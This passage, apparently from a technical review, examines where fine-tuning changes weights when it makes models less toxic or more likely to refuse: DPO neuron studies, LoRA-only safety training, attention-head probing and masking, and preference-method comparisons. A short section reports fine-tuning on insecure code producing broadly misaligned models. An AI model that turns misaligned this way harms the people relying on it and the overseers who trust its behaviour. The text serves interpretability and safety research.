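To confirm that the toxic neurons were merely inactive, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of seven of them by ten in the fine-tuned model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above that of the original model. Fine-tuning had reduced toxicity without large changes to the weights, in the attention heads or anywhere else, so a finding that QK weights barely moved during fine-tuning would not refute the claim about values.

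### Opposing changes across thousands of neurons

Changes in the toxic neurons' activations explain only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's drop in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in each of the other two.

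| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The rest comes from neurons throughout the MLPs. Their output vectors again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, but Yang and colleagues found small changes in activation almost everywhere. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less along the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. The drop in toxicity is the net effect of these opposing changes.

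The last column of the table comes from patching only the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO. These form four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell in the neurons that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away. Patching all four groups reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, probably because it leaves out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity rose.

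Patching activations cannot show which weights changed, because attention heads in the same and earlier layers contribute to each neuron's input. The shifts that Yang and colleagues measured in MLP neurons could therefore come partly from changed QK or OV weights, a possibility neither study tested.

Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without training the model. They adjusted activations directly, based on how each neuron's output vector lines up with the toxic direction, and could match or beat DPO in all four models. Wang and Veitch similarly made a model more truthful without fine-tuning, by adding fixed vectors to head outputs. So, strictly, no weight needs to change for a model to become less toxic or more truthful. A useful test has to identify which weights need to change when training produces the behaviour.

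### How a tiny change can have a large effect

A change to a single matrix can be decisive even when the cosine between its old and new versions is close to 1. Let $W$, a stand-in for $W_{QK}$, be a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. The score for a query-side input $x$ and a key-side input $y$ is then $x^T W y$. The norm of $W$ is about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$.

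Now add the rank-one matrix $\Delta W = 10\,uv^T$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors of length 1. This change has norm 10, which is 1% of the norm of $W$. It is also almost perpendicular to $W$, because $W$ is random, so the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.01^2}} \approx 0.99995$$

For the inputs $x = u$ and $y = v$, the old score $u^T W v$ is a random number with standard deviation 1. The change adds $10\,(u \cdot u)(v \cdot v) = 10$, or ten standard deviations. For two random inputs of length 1, the change adds $10\,(x \cdot u)(v \cdot y)$. Each dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, so the score changes by about 0.01.

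| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the matrix | 1,000 | 1,000.05 |
| Cosine with the original | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Largest singular value | About 63 | About 63 |
| Typical score for random inputs of length 1 | Within 1 or so of zero | Moves by about 0.01 |
| Score for the inputs $u$ and $v$ | Within 1 or so of zero | Within 1 or so of 10 |

If $u$ meant "end of a question" and $v$ meant "dangerous topic", this change would strongly shift the head's attention on exactly the prompts where refusal matters. Suppose the head divides its attention equally between two tokens, and the score of one rises by 10. Without scaling, that token's share rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999. With the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and 64-dimensional query and key vectors, the score rises by only 1.25, but the share still rises to 0.78.

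The singular values of $W'$ do not reveal the change either. A random matrix of this size has singular values up to about 63, so a change of size 10 does not stand out. The change is easy to see in the difference $\Delta W$, which has only one non-zero singular value. Subtracting the checkpoints and decomposing the difference therefore works better than comparing the checkpoints' singular values.

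In a real checkpoint, the difference also includes every other change that fine-tuning made. Suppose these other changes add independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every entry. The noise has norm 100, ten times that of the rank-one change, but its largest singular value is only about 6, so the rank-one change still stands out. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the noise has singular values up to about 32, and the rank-one change no longer stands out.

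The noise also shows that the norm of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 lowers the cosine to about 0.995 but moves the score for $u$ and $v$ by only about 0.1. Its norm is ten times that of the earlier change, but its effect on this score is about a hundredth as large.

Real QK weights differ from this example in that their entries aren't random, their rank is at most $d_k$, and the vectors in the residual stream are spread unevenly across directions. GPT-2 may not contain a change like this, since Lee and colleagues explain its lower toxicity by many small changes that add up. But a cosine of 0.99 is compatible with a change of up to 14% of a matrix's norm, far more than the 1% in the example. To find out whether a change matters, an experimenter has to run prompts through the model and compute the weight term on the inputs those prompts produce.

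### Changed connections and changed components

Circuit analysis measures a change by its effect on a task rather than by its size. A circuit is a small part of a model that roughly reproduces the whole model's behaviour on one task. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the connections through which one component's output affects another. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits of models before, during and after fine-tuning on five kinds of mathematics problem.

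The team chose problems that the models initially did poorly on. On one set of additions and subtractions, for example, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79%. To find a circuit, they estimated how much the output would change if they replaced the signal along each edge with the signal from an altered problem, such as one with a different operator. They kept the 5% of edges with the largest effects. By their measure, the circuits reproduced more than 80% of the full model's performance in most cases, even before fine-tuning.

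From one checkpoint to the next, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to the number of each in the initial circuit. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers. This fits the idea that fine-tuning reconnects components the model already has, and one might take this as support for the idea that attention changes.

But an edge can change even when the QK weights don't, because its score depends on inputs as well as weights, as with the connections that Chen and colleagues measured. Part of the difference between edges and nodes may also come from the method. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, while an edge drops out when its own score falls below the threshold.

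Wang and colleagues tested whether the changed edges were useful. They found the five layers with the most edge changes and fine-tuned the original model again, with LoRA additions of rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere. This reached 82.7% on additions and subtractions up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. The changed edges therefore indicate in which layers training is effective, but they do not distinguish between QK weights, OV weights and MLPs within a layer.

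### Reading the parts of an attention matrix

To distinguish a new encoding from a re-weighted old one, a researcher needs to know what the QK weights respond to, which the raw matrices don't show. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) presents adversarial parameter decomposition, a method from the research company Goodfire that makes parts of these matrices readable. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them at any one token. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged, even if an optimizer picks the most damaging combination.

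Splitting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ also splits the attention score. Suppose query piece $c$ reads direction $r_c$ of the residual stream and writes $p_c$ into the query vector, while key piece $m$ reads $t_m$ and writes $z_m$ into the key vector. Leaving out token positions and scaling, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,m} (r_c \cdot x_i)\,(p_c \cdot z_m)\,(t_m \cdot x_j)$$

The first factor shows whether the current token activates the query piece, and the last factor shows whether the earlier token activates the key piece. The middle factor shows how strongly the two pieces are linked. It depends only on the weights and, in models with rotary encoding, the distance between the tokens. Kamath and colleagues similarly split the score into pairs of features, but the pieces here come from the weights themselves.

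Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In one attention layer, they found 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, many with a recognisable role. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece responds to the word "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", which helps the model recognise constructions such as "it is unusual". Another pair of pieces, active on almost every token, makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece of that pair sharply reduced this attention.

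Most query and key pieces have weight in every head of their layer. Comparing checkpoints head by head could therefore split one mechanism into several small changes that each look unimportant.

In the clearest example of a concept moving through attention, the model is given "The princess lost" and predicts "her". An important part of this prediction depends on pieces of the V and output matrices in the last layer, which carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The query and key pieces involved are active on nearly all tokens and make the model attend to the previous word, so the QK weights help move the concept without encoding it.

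Researchers could decompose a base model and its fine-tuned version and compare the pieces. New pairs of pieces would suggest new encoding, while stronger or weaker links between old pairs would suggest re-weighting. They would first need a more reliable decomposition. When Braun and colleagues kept only the pieces that the method marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of an optimizer's search for damaging combinations, but after 160 steps the output bore little relation to the original model's.

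The "princess" example also shows how easy it is to mistake a small set of weights for a complete explanation. Braun and colleagues found six pieces that on their own gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimizer chose which of the supposedly unimportant pieces to switch back on, and by how much. The six pieces were enough to produce the word, but they left out much of what the model does to arrive at it. A more robust version of the circuit had 150 pieces.

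### Training with the query and key weights frozen

In the second test, an experimenter freezes the QK weights, fine-tunes the rest of the model and checks whether the behaviour appears. If it does, that model can learn the behaviour without changing its QK weights. The cause in this fine-tuned model must then be changed inputs or a change elsewhere, because new encoding and re-weighting both require new QK weights.

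Three further conclusions would go too far:

- Ordinary fine-tuning may still change the QK weights, because nothing prevents it from doing so when they are free to move.
- In a model fine-tuned the ordinary way, restoring the old QK weights may still remove the behaviour. Only copying weights between checkpoints can test this.
- The frozen QK weights may still matter, because their heads keep working on changed inputs.

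Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without changing its attention weights. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. In their standard set-up, they added rank-one LoRA updates only to the MLP matrices, leaving every attention matrix unchanged. Another model then judged whether the fine-tuned models answered 310 requests that violate usage policies safely.

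The models trained only in their MLPs became about as safe as models trained in all their weights. They also kept nearly all of their ability at mathematics, science and programming, which full fine-tuning reduced. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman also added LoRA updates to the attention matrices (query, key, V and output), but the balance of safety and reasoning stayed about the same. Training only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP, worked even better than training all three.

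The same paper shows that full fine-tuning changes more than it needs to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of the weight changes in the fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. The stable rank of a matrix is its squared norm divided by the square of its largest singular value, so a rank-one change has a stable rank of 1. In most layers, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100. Full fine-tuning therefore spread its changes over dozens of directions, although one direction per MLP matrix was enough for similar safety. An analyst who saw only those changes could not have told which ones the refusals required.

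These results cover only part of what a value commitment requires. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested plain requests and did not try to get around the refusals, so it is unknown whether the refusals would hold under pressure. The models also derive from the Qwen and Llama families, and training them to reason may have weakened an existing tendency to refuse without removing it. If so, changes to the MLPs might restore that tendency more easily than they could create a new one.

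### Attention-only and MLP-only training

If fine-tuning needed to store something in the attention weights, training only those weights should work at least as well as training only the MLPs. Many researchers added LoRA only to attention matrices, as its developers originally recommended. But in *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, attention-only training did clearly worse than MLP-only training. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Qwen model, with a search for the best learning rate in every condition.

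With Llama, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, even though it trained slightly more parameters (about 250 million versus 240 million). The number of trainable parameters therefore doesn't explain the difference. Applying LoRA to both attention and the MLPs did no better than applying it to the MLPs alone. The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

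Thinking Machines measured how well the models predicted the training responses, or how often they solved the problems. Neither is a good measure of values. A model's average error may barely change when it starts to refuse a few kinds of request, so weights that have little effect on that average could still affect what the model refuses.

Other comparisons favour attention. *Sparse Matrix in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a method that trains a selected 0.86% of LLaMA-7B's parameters on common-sense questions. The result was 2.0% better when all of these parameters were in the query, key and value matrices than when they were all in the MLPs. *ALPS* (2025) covers general tasks, mathematics and programming. Models trained with their attention heads frozen did much worse than fully fine-tuned ones, while models in which only 10% or 30% of the heads could change did better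 than fully fine-tuned ones.

The comparisons probably conflict because they use different tasks and training methods. For instance, *Sparse Matrix in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* selects small blocks of the matrices with the largest gradients, whereas LoRA adds a low-rank change to a whole matrix. None of these comparisons trains the query and key matrices alone, so even a clear advantage for attention could come from the V matrix.

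Fine-tuning can also change weights in one part of a model while the effect appears in another. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) applied LoRA updates only to the query, key and value matrices, so the MLP weights could not change. It then intervened on the output of each MLP and each attention block and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%. The split was nearly the same on all four datasets, which included Chinese text, English text and code.

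The changed attention matrices altered what the heads wrote to the residual stream, and the unchanged MLPs then processed those altered outputs. Someone who only patched activations might have concluded that this fine-tuning had mainly changed the MLPs.

### Emergent misalignment and low-rank updates

Emergent misalignment is harder to assess in this way because typical experiments let the QK weights change. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for example, applied rank-32 LoRA updates to the query, key, value and output matrices and to all three MLP matrices. Lowering the rank to one would not by itself freeze the QK weights, since rank-one updates can be added to a single MLP matrix or to every matrix in the model.

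Rank seems to affect which behaviour the model learns. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA updates of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Broad misalignment was most common at rank 1 and fell almost to zero as the rank rose, with the models becoming more like fully fine-tuned ones. At higher ranks the models also answered more often with code instead of prose, but this doesn't explain the drop, because the misaligned share of coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

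One interpretation in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* is that a rank-one update has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code. The easiest way to produce such code would then be to strengthen a general direction for misalignment that the model already has. With more capacity, the model could learn the narrow habit without strengthening that direction.

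Every test that restricts training has a serious problem, because the restriction can change what the model learns as well as where it learns it. If a model becomes broadly misaligned with its QK weights frozen, those weights did not need to change, but the model may have become misaligned in a way that it would not under ordinary fine-tuning. Experimenters should therefore also train an unrestricted model on the same data and check that the two behave alike on prompts very different from the training examples.

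## Probing attention heads for values

Probing only reads the activations of finished checkpoints, so it can't change what a model learns, as freezing weights during training can. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a vector inside the model whether, for instance, a text is honest or dishonest. If a probe on one attention head succeeds where probes on most other heads fail, that head carries unusually clear information about honesty. Whether this is evidence about the query-key (QK) weights depends on which of the head's vectors the probe reads.

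### How to probe a head

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts labelled for the value, such as answers to questions marked honest or dishonest.
2. Run each text through the model and record every head's output at one position, usually the last token. This output is the weighted average of the V vectors, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. Train a separate probe on each head's outputs.
4. Measure each probe's accuracy on held-out texts, which played no part in training.

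The probe is normally a logistic classifier. It gives the probability that a text expresses the value as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot z + b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a vector as long as the head's output and $b$ is a constant. Training chooses both to minimise $-\sum_n [y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)]$, where $y_n$ is 1 for texts that express the value and 0 for the others.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the test answers are honest, a probe that always answers "honest" is right 70% of the time. Testing many heads also makes it more likely that some probe will score well by luck. On 200 test texts, half of them honest, a probe that guesses at random has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If 1,024 heads were tested and their probes guessed independently, the best probe would score about 61%. An experimenter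 who picks heads by their test accuracy should therefore measure that accuracy again on new texts.

Control labels help show whether a probe's accuracy depends on the value. In the simplest version, the experimenter shuffles the labels, retrains every probe and records the best accuracy, which should fall to chance level. In a harder version, each topic gets a random label, so all answers about medicine might be labelled "honest" and all answers about law "dishonest". A probe can then do well on new questions only by recognising the topic. If probes learn these arbitrary labels as easily as the real ones, high accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the head does anything special with honesty. Answer length needs a similar check, since refusals are often shorter than harmful answers.

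To check whether fine-tuning added the information a probe finds, the experimenter trains a second probe on the same head of the base model, with the same texts and labels. If the second probe does equally well, fine-tuning did not put the information there. Applying the fine-tuned model's probe to the base model without retraining tests whether both models represent the distinction along the same direction. That probe can fail even when the base model carries the information along a different direction.

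### Outputs, queries and keys

A probe on a head's output reads what the head has moved, which depends on the V vectors as well as on attention. Leaving out the constant, the probe's score is

$$\theta \cdot z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\theta \cdot v_j)$$

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, as it would if its QK weights were all zero. Suppose also that $\theta \cdot v_j$ is 5 at the token "poison" and 0 everywhere else. The score is then 0.5 for a request about poison and 0 for a harmless request, so the probe can separate the two perfectly even though the QK weights contribute nothing. If fine-tuning changed the QK weights so that "poison" received 90% of the attention, the score would rise to 4.5 and be easier to distinguish from noise. But a larger V vector at "poison" could produce the same rise.

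Testing the QK weights requires probing the query and key vectors before the rotation that encodes position. The experimenter would read queries at the position where the model starts its answer. Keys should be read at the tokens of the request, because a head that detects danger has to detect it from those tokens.

Even if a probe on the queries succeeds, the query weights may not have contributed anything. Since $q = W_Q x$, the probe's score is $\theta \cdot q = (W_Q^T \theta) \cdot x$, so a probe on the query is a probe on the residual stream $x$ restricted to directions in the row space of $W_Q$. In Llama 3.1 8B, each head's $W_Q$ maps 4,096 dimensions to 128, and even a random projection to 128 dimensions may preserve a strong distinction. A random matrix of the same shape is therefore a useful control.

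An experimenter can separate the effects of changed weights and changed inputs by testing them in different combinations. Let $W_Q$ and $x$ be the query matrix and residual stream of the original model, and $W'_Q$ and $x'$ those of the fine-tuned model. If a probe succeeds on $W'_Q x'$ but fails on $W_Q x'$, the new matrix preserves a distinction in the input that the old one would have lost. If the probe succeeds on both but fails on $W_Q x$, the distinction comes from the changed input. The same comparison works for keys.

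The attention scores must also depend on the distinction. Moving a query by $a\theta$ changes the score for token $j$ by $a\,(\theta \cdot k_j)/\sqrt{d_k}$. If this change is the same for every token, it has no effect on attention, however accurate the probe is.

### Value heads in six models

Ma and colleagues probed head outputs in six models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They tested six dimensions: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last three describe the quality or style of a response and are not values in the ordinary sense, but they are useful for comparison.

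The labels came from three public datasets:

- For honesty, the team used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers.
- For harmlessness, they used pairs of responses from Anthropic's human-preference data, counting the response that people preferred as harmless and the other as harmful.
- For the remaining dimensions, they used HelpSteer2, in which responses have ratings from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, they compared responses rated 4 with those rated 0 or 1.

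The harmlessness labels are rough, because the rejected response in a pair may be only slightly worse than the preferred one. A probe that separates the two responses could be detecting general answer quality rather than harmlessness.

In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of the heads reached an accuracy above 0.8 for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and coherence. More heads were accurate for complexity and verbosity, which are easier to see on the surface of a text. Accurate heads were similarly sparse in the other five models, and in all of them the best heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness were mostly in the middle layers.

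Ma and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had read a question and a finished answer. Their probes therefore measure whether a head carries information about an answer that someone else wrote. The heads that detect a dishonest answer could differ from those that determine what the model writes, so the team also tested what happens without the value heads.

They masked a head by multiplying its V vectors by 0.001, which leaves its attention pattern unchanged but removes nearly all of its output:

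$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i k^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \cdot 0.001\, v$$

For each dimension, they masked the 15% of heads with the highest probe accuracy and compared the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. Another model, Qwen3-30B, judged each answer on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For harmlessness, it judged responses to harmful requests and counted a refusal as safe. On 50 answers, its verdicts agreed closely with a human annotator's on harmlessness (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and less closely on honesty (0.62).

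The table gives the share of positive verdicts for Llama 3.1 8B, with the mean and standard deviation over five random sets of heads. The harmlessness figures come from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Dimension | No masking | Random heads masked | Value heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.34 |
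| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 ± 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.96 |

Masking the honesty heads lowered honesty from 0.61 to 0.14, while masking random heads lowered it to 0.41 in the first draw and 0.40 on average. The gap was larger for helpfulness, which was 0.34 with the selected heads masked and 0.77 with random heads masked. In all six models, masking the selected heads reduced honesty, helpfulness and coherence more than masking random heads did on average. The probes therefore find heads that matter more than most for these judgements.

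But the heads with the best probes may not be the ones that matter most. An earlier test on the same model masked only the 10% of heads with the highest probe accuracy. Helpfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while masking the top 15% took it down to 0.34. Most of the drop came when the next 5% of heads, which have lower probe accuracy, were also masked. Either those heads are more important than their accuracy suggests, or the model can lose a certain number of heads before it breaks down. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that a value is stored in a very small group of heads. In Qwen3-8B, the masked 15% contains at least five times as many heads as the group with probe accuracies above 0.8.

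The choice of labels also affects which heads the probes select. When Ma and colleagues counted only responses rated 0 as incoherent, instead of those rated 0 or 1, the probes selected a different set of heads. Masking the first set had lowered coherence from 0.79 to 0.22, but masking the new set raised it slightly, to 0.85. Ma and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer their original labels, which were better balanced. The result also shows that a small change to one threshold can determine whether a probe finds heads with a large effect on coherence or heads with little effect.

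Strengthening the value heads did much less than masking them. The team strengthened each head by adding to its output a multiple of the difference between its average outputs on positive and negative examples. Honesty rose from 0.62 to 0.69 in Yi-1.5-9B and from 0.61 to 0.64 in Llama 3.1 8B. Harmlessness changed by at most three percentage points in the larger model of each family, and in Qwen3-8B it fell by one point.

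### Are value heads specific to one value?

The evidence for specific heads is weakest for harmlessness, the value closest to refusal. The next table shows the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench for all six models.

| Model | No masking | Random heads masked | Harmlessness heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | 0.34 |
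| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.55 ± 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.35 ± 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.16 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.09 |

Removing random heads from Yi-1.5-9B had as much effect as removing its harmlessness heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the first random set lowered the rate of safe responses to 24%, compared with 34% for the harmlessness heads, but the average over five random sets was above 34%. Ma and colleagues describe Yi-1.5-6B as collapsing without its harmlessness heads, but it gave safe responses to only 16% of these requests before any heads were removed.

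The reported differences for harmlessness are statistically significant in four of the six models. The test compares the result for the selected heads with the average of five random sets, which is a weaker standard than showing that random sets rarely do as much damage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmlessness result is only 1.5 standard deviations below the average for random sets, so a random set might do as much damage fairly often. The honesty result is 3.1 standard deviations below, which is much harder to explain by chance.

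The heads for different values also overlap heavily. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the top 15% is about 154. Of these, 95 are in the top 15% for both harmlessness and honesty, compared with about 23 expected by chance. Harmlessness and helpfulness share 86. In its theoretical argument for combining interventions, the team assumes that most heads serve only one value, but these counts contradict that assumption. The team also finds that masking one value's heads usually affects that value most, but that it affects the others too.

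Directions can still differ within a shared head. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmlessness direction is on average 94 degrees from the honesty direction and 64 degrees from the helpfulness direction. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly always within about 10 degrees of a right angle, so the 94-degree angle suggests that the harmlessness and honesty directions are unrelated. The 64-degree angle shows a real similarity between harmlessness and helpfulness, perhaps because annotators preferred well-written answers in both datasets. Shared heads with separate directions would be consistent with these heads carrying a lot of information about a text, including its honesty and harmlessness.

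If masking value heads affects only values, it should also leave the model's ordinary language intact. With its harmlessness heads masked, Qwen3-8B went from refusing to design a lottery scam to attempting one, but its new answer repeated the same sentence several times. Ma and colleagues checked for general damage by measuring perplexity on two collections of ordinary prose. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 10.14 whether they masked no heads, value heads or random heads.

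The figures are identical to two decimal places for all four models tested, all three values and both collections. This is hard to believe, because removing a sizeable share of a model's heads would normally change its predictions at least slightly, and random masking was enough to lower honesty by a third. The masking may not have been active during this test. The figures are therefore poor evidence that masking left the model's other behaviour intact.

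Even a perfectly specific result would not support the claim about QK weights, because this kind of masking shows only that a head's output mattered. The same applies to similar experiments that remove heads linked to refusal.

Ma and colleagues did not compare any fine-tuned model with its base version, so their results don't show what fine-tuning did. Part of their evidence that value heads are intrinsic is that models in the same family have similar patterns, but two Qwen models could resemble each other because their developers fine-tuned them in similar ways.

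### A distinction the base model can represent but does not use

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous submission to an interpretability workshop, compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. Both receive 100 moral dilemmas, half based on *Attack on Titan* and half on *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract description of the same event, and the model has to judge whether the actions were justified.

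The measure of judgement is the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" as its next word. Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. In the instruction-tuned model, this difference was 12.18 higher on average with the sympathetic version than with the condemning one. In the pretrained model, the average increase was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

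Linear probes could still distinguish the two versions in both models. The probes used the residual stream at the last token, and each was tested on a dilemma whose three versions had all been left out of its training data, so it could not rely on having seen the story before. The best accuracy was 0.92 in the pretrained model and 0.97 in the tuned one. The pretrained model therefore represented the difference between a sympathetic account and a condemning one, but this had no measurable effect on its answer.

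A second measurement shows how the tuned model connects the distinction to its answer. At each layer, *Decoded but Unused* takes the average difference in the residual stream between sympathetic and condemning versions, $\delta_{\text{frame}}$. It compares this with the direction that directly raises "Yes" over "No" in the model's final step, $\delta_{\text{judge}}$:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta_{\text{frame}} \cdot \delta_{\text{judge}}}{\|\delta_{\text{frame}}\|\,\|\delta_{\text{judge}}\|}$$

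If $\rho$ is zero, the framing does not push directly towards either answer. In the pretrained model, $\rho$ stayed within about 0.05 of zero at all 34 layers. In the tuned model, it was below 0.05 up to layer 22 and then rose to 0.31 at layer 25, about 8.4 times the pretrained model's value at the same layer.

Two interventions suggest that the tuned model uses this information. The first, activation patching, copied the residual stream at layer 20 from one version of a dilemma into a run on the other. Depending on the direction, this transferred 52% or 89% of the difference in judgement. The second replaced the outputs of ten heads in layers 23 to 25 with their averages over the dataset. This reduced the gap between sympathetic and condemning versions from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads hardly changed it.

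Further checks narrow the possible explanations for the effect. Replacing the characters' names with neutral labels reduced the gap on the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas but did not remove it. Positive and negative descriptions of food, music and weather gave a $\rho$ of only 0.02 at layer 25, so not every pleasant description pushes the tuned model towards "Yes". The difference in judgement also appeared in nine other instruction-tuned models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, although none of these had a pretrained version for comparison.

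*Decoded but Unused* concludes that instruction tuning changes how the model uses an existing representation, which fits re-weighting better than new encoding. A simpler possibility is that instruction tuning taught the model to answer questions in general, including moral ones. Pretrained models have little training in answering questions, so the pretrained Gemma's preference for "Yes" or "No" might not respond sensibly to any text. Asking the pretrained model equally simple factual questions would help distinguish these explanations.

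The probes may also be detecting an account's framing rather than a moral judgement, since sympathetic and condemning accounts use different words. Their accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer, including the earliest, where a model has processed little beyond the words themselves. Separate probes succeeded in the two models, so both contain the distinction, but they may not represent it in the same way.

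The ten heads are also not evidence that fine-tuning changed the QK weights, because replacing a head's output with an average removes the effects of its attention and its V vectors together.

### Six kinds of fine-tuning

If fine-tuning improves a model's behaviour by making its values clearer inside the network, probe accuracy should rise too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of learning from preferences. PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning; DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn directly from pairs of better and worse responses; and KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable.

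The team applied each method to three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They called them base models, but all three were public versions that were already instruction-tuned. Each method trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the query, key, V and output matrices and left the MLPs unchanged.

For every prompt, the team recorded the residual stream at the end of the preferred response, $x_c$, and of the rejected one, $x_r$. They trained a logistic probe with $x_c - x_r$ as the positive example and $x_r - x_c$ as the negative one. Subtracting removes much of what the two responses share, such as the prompt's topic. It also makes the task easier, since the probe only has to identify the better of two responses.

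The table compares the probes with scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which another model marks the answers out of ten.

| Method | Accuracy of preference probes | MT-Bench, Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | Higher | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Higher | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | About the same | 6.62 | 7.33 |
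| DPO | Lower | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | Lower | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Probe accuracy and conversation scores did not rise and fall together. KTO made preferences easiest to read from the residual stream, but its scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell slightly. DPO's scores rose slightly even though it made preferences harder to read in both models. SimPO gave the best score for Llama without improving probe accuracy. Only ORPO lowered both, and it also made the models much worse in general. An auditor would therefore rank the methods quite differently by probe accuracy than by conversation scores. MT-Bench doesn't measure values, so a test of honesty or harmlessness would make the comparison stronger.

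Sinha and colleagues also investigated why accuracy changed. They trained crosscoders, which describe two models' activations using a shared set of features, and examined how each feature changed. All six methods kept most of the starting model's features. DPO rotated many of them, which may have damaged a distinction that the starting model already made. ORPO mainly weakened the features. KTO introduced a few new features, which seemed to add to the existing distinction.

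These results are consistent with preference training mostly adjusting what is already in the model. They also show that changing only the attention matrices can make a preference easier or harder to read from the residual stream. But each method changed all four kinds of attention matrix, and the team did not test which changes affected the probes or the behaviour, so the role of the QK weights remains unclear.

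### Values in the residual stream and in MLP neurons

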